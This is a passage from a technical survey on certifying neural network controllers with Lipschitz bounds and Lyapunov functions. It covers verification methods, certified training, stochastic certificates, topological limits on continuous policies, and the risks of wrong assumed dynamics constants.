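Since then, researchers have verified larger systems by computing bounds on v for a whole box of states at once. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) do this in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions of its input, then combines these into linear bounds on the final result. If the bounds don't prove the decrease condition for the box, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts, which is known as branch and bound.

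Linear bounds keep the information about direction that Lipschitz constants lose. In the simplified pendulum, the policy u = −0.7x opposes the lean. The bounds express both 1.2x and −0.7x in terms of the same x, so they add up to exactly 0.5x. With v = |x|, two boxes, one for each sign of x, are enough to prove that v halves at every step for all leans up to 1. The uneven grid of Bobiti and Lazar needed 42 cells and left out the leans below 0.001. Real systems need many more boxes, because sines, torque limits and larger networks make the linear bounds less exact.

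States near the goal remain difficult to verify. Yang and colleagues bias the verifier toward splitting boxes at the goal, as in the two-box example. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) instead proves the decrease near the goal with a separate formula and uses solvers, both dReal and α,β-CROWN, only for the remaining states.

Yang and colleagues also changed the condition that the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required v to fall everywhere in a chosen box B and then took the largest level set that fits inside it. The new condition is that every state x in B satisfies at least one of the following:

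- v(x) is at least ρ.
- v falls by at least a fraction κ in the next step, and the next state is still in B.

The set of states in B with v below ρ is then a region of attraction, even if it touches the edge of B. For example, let the closed loop be x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t in the plane, with v = ‖x‖² and B the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The old method certifies the largest circle inside the square, and the new one certifies the whole square, which has 27 per cent more area. The difference is greater when v cannot decrease everywhere in B. For a simulated quadrotor, a search could always find violations of the old condition during training.

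To find violations, Yang and colleagues use gradient ascent, which is much faster than a solver but may miss some. They run the verifier only after training. Their Lyapunov network is

v(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary network, x* the goal and R a trained matrix. This is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere for any weights, so there is no need to verify that part. A penalty on the size of the weights indirectly lowers the networks' Lipschitz constants and makes verification easier, but it does not set a bound.

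They also certified policies that do not observe the full state. A second network estimates the state from the observations, and the certificate covers both the true state and the error in the estimate. One of these policies flies a quadrotor at constant height using six lidar distances. The sensor readings in these tests are exact, and only the initial state is uncertain, so the certificate does not cover wrong observations in the sense used earlier.

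### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network without known violations can still take hours to verify, because the bounds on each box may be loose. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train the network using these bounds. They cover the whole region with boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each box, and lower that bound by gradient descent. After each pass through the boxes, the program splits those that still fail. For the quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million, and at the end of training 95.6 per cent of them passed without further splitting. The verifier starts from these boxes and splits only those that still fail.

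The table compares verification times and the sizes of the certified regions. The last column gives the share of the volume of the box B that each region covers.

| System | State variables | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Increase in certified region | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with strong motor | 2 | 33 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Cart that balances a pole | 4 | – | 2.7 seconds | – | 8% |
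| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16.5 times | 1.0% |
| Same, with lidar only | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times | 0.1% |

The shares in the lower rows are small partly because those systems have more dimensions. In eight dimensions, a box 43 per cent as wide as B in each direction has only 0.1 per cent of B's volume. For most systems, training took longer than with the earlier method, up to two hours for the quadrotor with lidar. Without the boxes from training, the verifier had not finished checking that system after 12 hours.

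The number of state variables now limits verification more than the number of units in the network, because the verifier divides the state space into smaller and smaller boxes. It examined about 18,000 boxes for the cart, 154 million for the quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar. Both teams say the main limitation of their work is that it handles only systems with few state variables. The humanoid robots described earlier have at least 24.

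These methods don't need a Lipschitz constant L_f for the dynamics, because the verifier works with the equation for f itself. The designer therefore has to know f exactly, which is a stronger assumption than knowing a bound on how steep it can be.

A Lipschitz bound can also speed up this kind of verification. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds both v and the policy from layers with a proven bound, including the Sandwich layers described earlier. It uses this bound to derive limits on the second and third derivatives of v, which make the estimate for each box more accurate. With only a bound L on the slope, the allowance for a box of half-width r is Lr. With the slope at the centre and a bound M on the second derivative as well, the allowance is Mr²/2. For L = M = 1 and r = 0.01, this reduces the allowance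 from 0.01 to 0.00005.

A Lipschitz bound on v does not rule out any certificate in principle, because v can be scaled down to meet the bound. For example, v/100 has the same level sets as v and decreases at the same states. Scaling does not make the check easier, because the decrease shrinks by the same factor as the allowance. Rescaling a policy, however, changes its actions, and Wei and colleagues suggest giving the policy a larger bound if it needs one.

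Wei and colleagues' certificate also covers disturbances. The designer assumes that a disturbance d enters the dynamics as Gd and that its size never exceeds a known function ε(x). The disturbance can raise v by at most ‖∇v(x)ᵀG‖ε(x), so the decrease condition has to hold with this amount added. Close to the goal, the disturbance can be stronger than the policy's effect, so the proof shows only that the system ends up within some distance of the goal and stays there, not that it converges. They tested the method in simulation on six systems, including a quadrotor in a plane and a robot arm.

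### Certificates for random systems

If random noise affects every step, v may rise at some steps under any policy, so researchers require v to fall only on average. A process that does not rise on average is called a supermartingale. Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks whose values form a supermartingale to prove that a system settles near its goal with probability 1.

Other certificates prove that a system probably reaches its goal without first entering a forbidden set. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, start from the following conditions for a success probability of at least p:

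- v is never negative, and it is at most 1 at every initial state.
- v is at least 1/(1 − p) at every forbidden state.
- Outside the goal set, v falls by at least some fixed ε per step on average, as long as it is below 1/(1 − p).

The system can enter the forbidden set only if v rises from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p). Because v is non-negative and falls on average, the probability of this is at most 1 − p. For p = 0.99, v would have to grow at least a hundredfold, and the probability of that is at most 1%.

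A computer checks the average decrease at the centres of small cells. If the points in a cell are at most τ from its centre in the ℓ1 norm, the average next value of v must be smaller than the lowest value of v in the cell by more than τK, where

K = L_v L_f (L_π + 1).

This allowance is the same as Berkenkamp and colleagues' but without the final L_v term, because the program bounds v within each cell directly. L_f is again an assumption about the system, and the noise must have a known distribution and a limited range.

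High success probabilities make this check very demanding. If an initial state and a forbidden state are 1 unit apart, v must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p) between them. For p = 99.9999 per cent, L_v is therefore at least 999,999. With L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, K is at least 2 million. At an initial state, v can fall by at most 1, so τ must be below 0.0000005.

Badings and colleagues avoid this by training the logarithm of v. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, which reduces the smallest possible Lipschitz constant from 999,999 to 13.8. The decrease condition becomes

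log E[exp(w(x_{t+1}))] ≤ w(x_t) − ε,

where w is the trained network and E the average over the noise. This is stricter than requiring w itself to fall on average, but Badings and colleagues find that the lower Lipschitz constant matters more.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants by giving each hidden unit its own weight in the norm. In the earlier network, which computes 0.1 ReLU(10x₁) + 10 ReLU(0.1x₂), each of the two layers has a constant of 10 in the ℓ1 norm, so the product is 100. Weighting changes in the first hidden unit by 0.1 and changes in the second by 10 gives both layers a constant of 1, so the product is 1, the network's true constant in this norm. They report that, with these improvements, they consistently verified success probabilities of up to 99.9999 per cent.

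*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses dReal to verify a related certificate and obtains larger regions than a polynomial method. It too describes systems with many variables as the main unsolved difficulty.

Chow and colleagues (2018) use "Lyapunov" for a different guarantee in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Like As and colleagues, they want to keep the expected total cost of an episode within a budget, d₀. Their Lyapunov function must be at least as large as the immediate cost plus its own expected value at the next state, and at most d₀ at the start. Summing these inequalities over an episode bounds the expected total cost by d₀. The function has to fall only by the cost incurred, so it can stay constant while the system moves through zero-cost states. It therefore does not prove convergence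 to a goal. It also limits the cost only on average.

### ContractionPPO

A contraction metric assigns a positive definite matrix M(x) to each state and measures the distance between two neighbouring trajectories as δᵀMδ, where δ is the difference between them. If this distance shrinks exponentially everywhere, all trajectories converge towards one another. With A as the Jacobian of the closed loop, the condition is that the matrix

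AᵀM + MA + dM/dt + αM

has no positive eigenvalues, for some rate α above zero. For dx/dt = 0.2x + u with u = −0.7x and M = 1, A is −0.5 and the expression is −1 + α, so the condition holds for rates up to 1.

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a metric with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train legged robots. A second network learns the metric M from the robot's full state, which is available in simulation, while the policy receives only sensor readings. The training loss penalizes sampled states where the distance does not shrink fast enough. Both networks use spectral normalization to limit their Lipschitz constants. After training, the robot runs only the policy.

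The certificate applies only to the simulated closed loop, and only on the set of states that training covered. Zinage and colleagues assume that the robot never leaves this set. They also present a theorem meant to extend the result to the real robot, using the Lipschitz constants of the policy and the metric. According to the theorem, the system contracts if the sum of the sizes of the terms in the contraction condition is less than α.

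But α enters the contraction condition with a plus sign, so the theorem as printed is wrong. The unstable system dx/dt = x, with no policy and M = 1, is a counterexample. The correct expression is 2 + α, which is always positive. The printed bound is 2 − α, which is negative for α = 3 even though the trajectories move apart exponentially. Correcting the sign does not fix the proof, because the condition would then require the sum of sizes and a positive α to be negative, which is impossible. As in the earlier examples, the sizes of the reactions alone cannot prove stability.

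The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. A four-legged robot had to do a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The results table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes for ContractionPPO, compared with failure rates of 99 per cent for ordinary PPO and 20 per cent for RMA, a method that adapts to changes in terrain and load. In the text, however, the rates are 10, 89 and 38 per cent respectively. With a fixed metric, M = I, the robot failed every time, so the learned metric seems to matter. On the real robot, the policy kept the handstand inside the circle in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which it had not encountered in training. Zinage and colleagues did not test PPO with spectral normalization alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the lower Lipschitz constant.

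## Which tasks can no Lipschitz policy solve well?

No training method or verifier can help if no policy within the Lipschitz bound can do the task. Raising the bound fixes this for some tasks, but in others every Lipschitz policy fails, however large its constant.

### When the best action jumps

Suppose that the best action is −1 for every negative x and +1 for every positive x. A policy with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least 2/L to change its action from −1 to +1, and its actions over that distance lie between the two. The policy u = Lx, cut off at ±1, has the shortest possible transition. Its action there is off by 0.5 on average, and at x = 0 its action is 0. The transition covers a quarter of the states between x = −1 and x = 1 if L = 4, and a hundredth if L = 100.

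The harm from a Lipschitz bound depends on how badly intermediate actions perform. In the pendulum swing-up of Barbara and colleagues, a weaker torque near a switching boundary only adds energy more slowly, and the pendulum soon swings out of the transition region. This would explain why a bound of 4 reduced performance so little, though a bound of 3 did harm it.

When a vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, steering between the two causes a collision. Suppose the vehicle moves forward at speed 1 and the policy chooses a sideways speed between −1 and 1. The obstacle is 1 ahead and extends 0.25 to either side of the centre line. A vehicle that starts far enough to one side must pass on that side. Under a continuous policy, which includes any Lipschitz policy, the vehicle's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle varies continuously with its starting position, so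 some starting positions in between lead to a crash.

A Lipschitz bound also sets a minimum width for this band. Two vehicles that start a distance d apart sideways are at most d·e^L apart when they reach the obstacle. The vehicles that crash must spread out over the obstacle's whole width of 0.5, so their starting positions fill a band at least 0.5e^(−L) wide. This minimum is 0.18 for L = 1, 0.009 for L = 4 and 0.00002 for L = 10. A steeper policy makes a crash less likely, but no finite L rules it out.

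### A loop around the obstacle

A robot that can stop and move in any direction has the same difficulty. If robots start from every point on a loop around the obstacle and all follow the same Lipschitz policy, those that start close together are still close together at any later time, so the loop moves without breaking. If every robot reached the goal safely, the loop would shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, which a loop of string around a post cannot do. At least one robot must therefore collide or never reach the goal.

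Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, cites a theorem of Milnor which implies that a region of attraction under a continuous policy must have the same topology as ordinary space, with no holes. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) states that a continuous policy among round obstacles has at least one saddle point per obstacle, where the robot stops short of the goal. The best possible result is therefore convergence from almost all starting states. A small disturbance usually moves a robot off a saddle point, but its escape can be slow. If the closed loop's velocity has Lipschitz constant λ, a robot one millionth of a metre from the saddle point needs at least about 14/λ seconds to get one metre away.

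The pendulum's state space also has a hole, because its angle runs round a circle. Every continuous policy therefore leaves some starting state from which the pendulum never settles upright. A network that receives the angle as a number between −180 and 180 degrees can avoid this, because both extremes represent the same hanging position and the network can give them opposite torques. But then a small sensor error at that position can reverse the torque, and the network's Lipschitz bound does not prevent this.

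### Brockett's condition

Even without obstacles, some systems can reach every state but cannot move directly in every direction. Write the dynamics in continuous time as dx/dt = f(x, u). In 1983 Roger Brockett found a condition that f must satisfy if a continuous policy is to stabilize a goal state, meaning that the system stays near the goal if it starts near it, and converges to it. In the form given by de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, the condition is that the equation

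f(x, u) = z

has a solution (x, u) for every sufficiently small vector z. In other words, every small velocity, in every direction, must be possible in some state with some action.

Brockett proved this for continuously differentiable closed loops, and Zabczyk extended it to continuous ones with unique trajectories (Kvalheim, 2023, *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*). If the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz, trajectories are unique, so the condition applies to every Lipschitz policy.

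With one state variable, the velocity must be negative to the right of the goal and positive to the left, so a continuous closed-loop velocity takes every small value in between. For more variables, Sontag sketches a proof with a Lyapunov function v. On the edge of a level set of v, the closed loop's velocity F(x) points inwards, and F(x) − z still points inwards if the constant vector z is small enough. A continuous velocity field that points inwards all round such a set must be zero somewhere inside, so F(x) = z at some state.

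The standard example of a system that fails is

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁.

If z = (0, 0, ε) with ε not zero, the first two equations require u₁ = u₂ = 0, but then dx₃/dt is 0 instead of ε. So no continuous policy that depends only on the state stabilizes the origin, and raising the Lipschitz bound doesn't help.

The system can still reach the origin from anywhere. If x₁ and x₂ go once round a closed loop, x₃ changes by twice the enclosed area. To get from (0, 0, 1) to the origin, the system can go clockwise round a circle of radius 0.4. All starting directions are equally good, but a policy has to pick one.

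Parking poses the same problem. Sontag uses a shopping cart with position (p, q) and heading θ, which can roll forwards or backwards and turn but cannot slide sideways. If one sets

x₁ = θ, x₂ = p cos θ + q sin θ, x₃ = θx₂ − 2(p sin θ − q cos θ),

the cart obeys the three equations above, with u₁ as its turning rate. A driver one metre to the side of a parking space has to manoeuvre back and forth, and can begin by turning either way. A car is more restricted than the cart, because it cannot turn on the spot.

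Aiming for a small region instead of an exact position doesn't remove the difficulty. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) extends Brockett's condition from single states to many larger sets, including solid balls. In the example, the velocity (0, 0, ε) is impossible at every state, so no continuous policy can push the system inwards everywhere on the surface of a ball. De Sa and Ames prove that a smooth safe policy exists if the action enters the dynamics linearly and, at every state in the permitted set, some action satisfies the barrier condition with a margin. No such policy exists for a ball in this example, so no barrier function for the ball can be satisfied with a margin at every state. The system can stay inside the ball by standing still, but it has no margin against disturbances.

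Passing Brockett's test does not prove that a continuous policy exists. Sontag describes a system that can move only along circles through the goal. It passes the test, but no continuous policy can solve it, for the same reason as with the loop around the obstacle. Kvalheim notes that a condition due to Coron detects more such cases, although Brockett's can be easier to check.

A task may also have a continuous policy that solves it but no Lipschitz policy that does. For the system dx/dt = x + u³ with the goal x = 0, Sontag gives the policy u = −∛(2x), which turns the equation into dx/dt = −x. This policy is not Lipschitz because its slope is infinite at the goal. If a policy has Lipschitz constant L and outputs zero at the goal, then |u³| ≤ L³|x|³, so every other state closer to the goal than L^(−3/2) moves away from it. That distance is 0.125 for L = 4 and 0.001 for L = 100.

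### Imitating an expert

Smooth policies can fail even when the expert they imitate is smooth. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study a learner that receives n recorded demonstrations of H steps each, does not know the dynamics, and cannot interact with the system. The expert's policy is deterministic, and both this policy and the dynamics are smooth and Lipschitz. The system is also incrementally stable, with deviations shrinking exponentially both under the expert's policy and without any control.

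The main theorem concerns imitators without memory. Their average action must have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and a slope that changes at a rate of at most M. They may add noise, but it must have the same distribution in every state. For a certain family of problems, some program can match the expert's actions on the expert's own runs with an expected error of order ε_n, which shrinks as n grows. But for every program that returns an imitator of this kind, there is a problem in the family where running the imitator costs more than running the expert, by at least a constant times

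min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to any method that uses the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with known rewards.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. With one choice of its parameter, they are as follows, where p⁺ and q⁺ are the next values of p and q:

| | System A | System B |
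|---|---|---|
| p⁺ | 1.5p + 0.75q + u₁ | −0.875p + 0.75q + u₁ |
| q⁺ | −0.75p + u₂ | u₂ |

Both systems settle without control. In the recordings that start here, p is always zero, and both experts choose u₁ = −0.75q and u₂ = 0. An imitator that copies this must still respond to nonzero p in some way, say by adding kp to u₁. Each step then multiplies p by 1.5 + k in system A and by −0.875 + k in system B. These factors differ by 2.375, so for any k, at least one has absolute value 1.1875 or more, which multiplies a deviation by at least 31 over 20 steps. System A was stable only because p and q affected each other, and the copied action cancels the effect of q on p. The full proof adds a nonlinear part that is hard to learn, which causes the imitator to make the initial error that moves p away from zero.

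Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a system built this way. During training, the error on unseen expert data fell, but the deviation in the imitator's own runs rose. Purely random actions kept the deviation smaller than any learned policy did, because the system is stable when left alone. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary imitation, as did policies that commit to several actions at a time.

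The theorem concerns the worst problem in a family and assumes the designer doesn't know the dynamics. If the designer knows them and accepts only imitators that make the closed loop incrementally stable, the extra cost is at most a constant times (2 + L_π) times the imitation error, so a smaller Lipschitz constant L_π lowers this bound. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's runs spread out enough in every direction to show how the expert reacts to deviations. However, if the system is unstable without control, in some problems with many state variables the error doubles at every step under any imitator, even one with memory and randomness.

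### Policies that vary with time

Simchowitz and colleagues also consider the one-variable system x_{t+1} = ±1.2x_t + u_t, where the learner does not know the sign. With the plus sign, this is the simplified pendulum. Under any policy u = kx, the deviation grows by at least 20 per cent per step for one of the two signs. A policy that alternates between −1.2x and +1.2x brings x to zero within two steps for either sign, because one of the two actions cancels the deviation. If the other action comes first, it multiplies the deviation by 2.4, so a barrier function must allow for that increase.

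For the parking problem, Sontag cites a general result by Coron that continuous policies π(x, t), which depend on time as well as state, can stabilize systems of this kind. The policy can still be Lipschitz in the state at any fixed time, which keeps the action error within L_π ε. The Lyapunov function then has to depend on time too, so a grid check needs an extra dimension.

The drawback is slow convergence. To remove a remaining error in x₃, the system must trace a loop whose area is half the error. But near the goal, a Lipschitz policy that outputs zero there takes only small actions, and the loop's area shrinks with the square of their size. Halving an error of 0.001 therefore takes about a thousand times as long as halving an error of 1.

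Letting the policy change over time does not help with the obstacle, because the loop of robots still moves without breaking. The same is true if every robot has a continuous memory, such as a recurrent network, that starts from the same value.

### Random choices

In the example with the unknown sign, a policy can also toss a coin at every step to choose between −1.2x and +1.2x. After ten steps, the chance that x is still nonzero is 1 in 1,024, but in that case the deviation has grown more than 6,000-fold. If the cost of a deviation is capped at 1, an initial deviation of 0.001 never leads to an expected cost above about 0.004. Without the cap, the average deviation grows by 20 per cent per step, the same rate as with no control.

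At an obstacle, the vehicle has to store the result of the toss. If it tosses again every 0.01 units of distance and always steers fully left or right, its 100 choices largely cancel out. A vehicle that starts on the centre line then gets past the obstacle only about 1 per cent of the time.

Randomness also changes what a designer can prove. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) describes how random control can make the distribution of states converge in systems where no smooth deterministic policy can stabilize a point. A designer can use certificates that decrease on average, like those for random systems in the previous section, but in general they bound only the probability of failure.

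### Switching with memory

A policy that switches abruptly and has no memory can pass an obstacle, but it is sensitive to wrong observations. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) demonstrates this in two simulations with sensor noise of size 0.1. In one, a vehicle trained with DQN, a common algorithm for discrete actions, started in the middle and drove into an obstacle because the noise kept changing which side it seemed to be on. In the other, a point trained with PPO had to move around a circle to a target and got stuck on the side opposite the target.

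Their solution trains two policies, one for each direction, on overlapping regions. On the circle, the clockwise policy covers angles from 0 to 1.13π and the other covers 0.87π to 2π. The program stores which policy is active and switches only when the measured state leaves that policy's region. With the same noise, the program reached the target from every starting point shown and also steered the vehicle past the obstacle. Neither policy has to reverse its action abruptly, so each could have a low Lipschitz bound.

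This method can keep a Lyapunov guarantee. Let v be the distance still to travel in the current direction, which is θ clockwise and 2π − θ anticlockwise. As the point moves, v falls. A switch from clockwise to anticlockwise at 1.13π also lowers v, from 1.13π to 0.87π. If the measured angle can be wrong by ε in either direction, the switch may come early, which can reduce this drop to as little as 0.26π − 2ε. The overlap must therefore be wider than 2ε to guarantee that v drops at every switch, whereas de Priester and colleagues require only that it be wider than the size of the noise. Their example meets both conditions.

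*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) proves both safety and convergence for a controller that switches between approaching the goal and going round the obstacle. So a controller with memory can preserve the barrier guarantee as well. Adding memory requires a second round of training or design, and a separate proof for each mode and for the switches between them. De Priester and colleagues argue that their second round of training should take no more computation than the first, since it starts from the trained policy.

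A simpler way to use memory is to hold each action for a while before choosing the next. Sontag reports a theorem that if suitable actions can bring a system to its goal from every state, then a possibly discontinuous policy can do so when a computer samples the state often enough. Such a system also has a continuous Lyapunov function, though it may have kinks. To tolerate observation errors, the computer must also avoid sampling too often, because each action needs enough time to outweigh the error. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* applies this approach to the parking system and allows for errors in the actions and small errors in the observations.

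### Bounds that vary by region or direction

A designer can also allow a steep policy only where the task needs one. With a bound of 40 near a switching line and 4 elsewhere, the action can change from −1 to +1 over a distance as short as 0.05 instead of 0.5. Observation errors near the line can change the action ten times as much. A Lyapunov proof is still possible, because the grid check can use a local constant for each region. For L_v = 1 and L_f = 1.2, L_Δv near the line rises from 7 to about 50, so the grid there must be about seven times as fine to prove the same decrease.

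Direction-dependent limits, like those He and Nakamura used on humanoids, can similarly let a policy react strongly to one variable and weakly to another, but they keep the guarantee only if the limits are proven. Brockett's condition and the loop argument still apply under either kind of limit, because a policy with a finite bound everywhere is still continuous.

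## What happens to the guarantees when the assumed bounds are wrong?

Even where a good Lipschitz policy exists, a Lyapunov certificate for it is valid only if the bounds used in the proof are correct. Some of these bounds describe networks the designer built, and others describe the machine being controlled. If a bound on the machine is wrong, a bad policy can pass every check.

### Which numbers are assumptions?

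The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues depends on the following quantities:

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| L_π and L_v, the constants of the policy and the Lyapunov function | Calculation, or the design of the networks |
| τ, the fineness of the grid | The designer's choice |
| L_h, the constant of the engineer's model h | Calculation from the model's equations |
| L_g, the constant of the model error g | Assumption |
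| B_g, the bound on the norm of g | Assumption |
| s, the noise level of the measurements | Assumption, which sensor tests can support |
| The initial policy and its safe set | Assumption, or a local proof if the dynamics near the goal are known |
| Exact observation of the state | Assumption |

In the earlier pendulum example, L_h is 1.1 and L_g is 0.1, so L_f is 1.2. A good physical model reduces how much the designer has to assume, which here is only L_g, a twelfth of L_f. But g includes everything the designer left out of the model, and an overlooked effect can have a much larger Lipschitz constant than the model does.

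For Gaussian processes, the factor β_n, which sets the width of the model's intervals, follows from B_g, s and the chosen confidence level. With other statistical models, such as ensembles of neural networks, the designer has to assume that the intervals are wide enough.

### A wrong constant for the dynamics

For the pendulum with a gain of 0.7 and v = |x|, an assumed L_f of 1.2 gives L_Δv = 3.04. If L_f is really 10 in part of the space, L_Δv is 18 there, and the grid must be about six times as fine to prove the same decrease. A system with four state variables would then need about 1,200 times as many points.

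A designer who doesn't know this will use the coarse grid and may certify a system that never reaches its goal. Suppose a worn spot in the hinge adds b(x) to the next lean, where b(x) is zero except between leans of 0.09 and 0.11. Between them, it rises with a slope of 8.8 to a plateau of 0.05 and falls back just as steeply, which makes L_f 10. The check passes at the grid points 0.09 and 0.11 because b(x) is zero there and the lean still halves. But a rod that starts at a lean of 0.104 moves to 0.102, then 0.101, and settles at 0.10 instead of upright.

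The margin at each grid point shows how large an error in L_f the certificate can tolerate. With τ = 0.01, the check at a lean of y remains valid for any L_f below (50|y| − 1)/1.7. This limit is about 2 at a lean of 0.09, 14 at 0.5 and 29 at 1. A designer could therefore report the certified region together with the largest L_f for which the proof holds.

Dynamics with impacts may have no finite Lipschitz constant L_f. Suppose two robots each lower a foot at 1 metre per second, one foot slightly higher than the other. If only the lower foot hits the floor and stops just before the end of a time step, the velocities then differ by 1 metre per second, however close together the feet started. If the floor gives slightly, L_f is finite but large. For a 1-kilogram foot, a floor stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre and a time step of 1 millisecond, the velocity changes by about 100 metres per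 second for each metre of difference in height.

### Estimating the constant from measurements

The obvious remedy is to measure how steep the dynamics are. Strongin's classical estimator, from 1973, takes the largest slope between any two measured points and multiplies it by a safety factor r:

r · max |f(x_i) − f(x_j)| / ‖x_i − x_j‖.

Without the factor r, the estimate is only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, because the samples may miss the steepest slope. In the hinge example, measurements at the grid points would miss the worn spot. The right value of r depends on how much the samples missed, which the designer doesn't know. Measurement noise can instead make the estimate too high. If two inputs are 0.001 apart and each output is off by up to 0.01, noise alone can produce a slope of 20.

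*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that no one can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every possible input. It instead constructs a lower confidence bound, which stays below the true constant with probability at least 1 − α, and suggests raising α to make an overestimate more likely. But raising α only raises the maximum probability of an overestimate, and does not guarantee the minimum probability that a safety proof would need.

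An additional assumption makes the problem solvable. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, ask how many samples any method needs if the function's second derivatives have a known limit K. For exact measurements on a cube of side M with d inputs, Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, gives the answer for the ℓ2 norm as at least

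(MK / 20ε)^d

samples to guarantee an error below ε for every such function. With M = 1, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 10^d. The dynamics take both state and action as input, so a cart that balances a pole has five inputs and needs at least 100,000 samples. A humanoid with 24 state variables and 12 motors needs at least 10³⁶.

Huang and colleagues also propose a method, LCLS, that matches this rate. It divides the input space into cells, fits a linear function to the samples in each cell and reports the steepest slope. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples, whereas Strongin's estimator compares every pair of samples. Noise makes the problem much harder. With five inputs, halving the error takes about 32 times as many measurements if they are exact, but more than 500 times as many if they are noisy.

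With a limit K on how fast the slope changes, measured slopes can give a proven bound. If exact measurements along a line are 0.02 apart and K is 20, the slope anywhere between two neighbouring points differs from the average slope between them by at most 0.4. For the pendulum without the worn spot, this proves that the slope in x is at most 1.6. The designer has to assume K instead of a limit on the slope itself. The worn hinge violates that assumption too, because the slope jumps there.

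Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use statistics of extreme values instead. They first train a model of the dynamics and then estimate the Lipschitz constant of its error:

1. Draw many random pairs of inputs and record the largest slope among them.
2. Repeat this to obtain a collection of largest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value, and test whether it matches the collection.
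4. Take the highest possible value of the fitted distribution as the estimate, and add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit.

The planner then uses the estimate L to decide where to trust the model. If every input in a region is within b of a training point, and the model's error at the training points is at most e, its error anywhere in the region is at most Lb + e. The planner keeps the system near the training data, in a region where this bound is small. Knuth and colleagues tested the method on models of a quadrotor and a seven-joint robot arm. A planner that used the same models but ignored their error could become unsafe.

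The method needs three such constants. If each estimate is high enough with probability 97.5 per cent, the guarantee for the whole plan is about 93 per cent, however long the plan is. But these probabilities are exact only with infinitely many pairs per batch, and a distribution can pass the test in step 3 without being the right one. In the hinge example, if a program draws 50,000 random pairs of leans between −1 and 1, there is a 45 per cent chance that no pair has both points on the same steep ramp. Every measured slope is then below the true value, and the fit has to extrapolate to reach it. The method also requires independent samples, noiseless dynamics and at least as many controls as state variables, which excludes a full pendulum with one motor.

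*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* recommends a similar fit to recorded data. Recordings cover only states the system has already visited, so they reveal little about how steep the dynamics are beyond the safe region. Adding samples improves the estimate slowly. According to *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), in the worst case the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point, and a good estimate needs two samples close to that point, on opposite sides of it.

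### The bound on the model error's norm

The Gaussian process intervals rely on B_g, which is harder to choose than a Lipschitz constant. It bounds a norm that depends on the chosen kernel. With the common squared exponential kernel of length scale ℓ, a ripple of frequency ω adds roughly exp(ω²ℓ²/4) times its height to the norm. Raising ωℓ from 2 to 4 doubles the ripple's slope but multiplies its norm by about 20.

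For the squared exponential kernel, a function with norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, so a B_g that is too low can invalidate both the intervals and L_f. But a Lipschitz function need not have a finite norm. For example, a spring that engages only on contact produces a force that is Lipschitz but has a kink. This kernel's function space contains only infinitely smooth functions, so no value of B_g is high enough for that force.

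Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the known formulas for the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Both papers concern a simpler problem than learning dynamics. A program tries settings, such as the gains of a controller, to find the one that performs best, and it must never try one that performs below a threshold. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for this problem, uses the same kind of intervals as the 2017 method.

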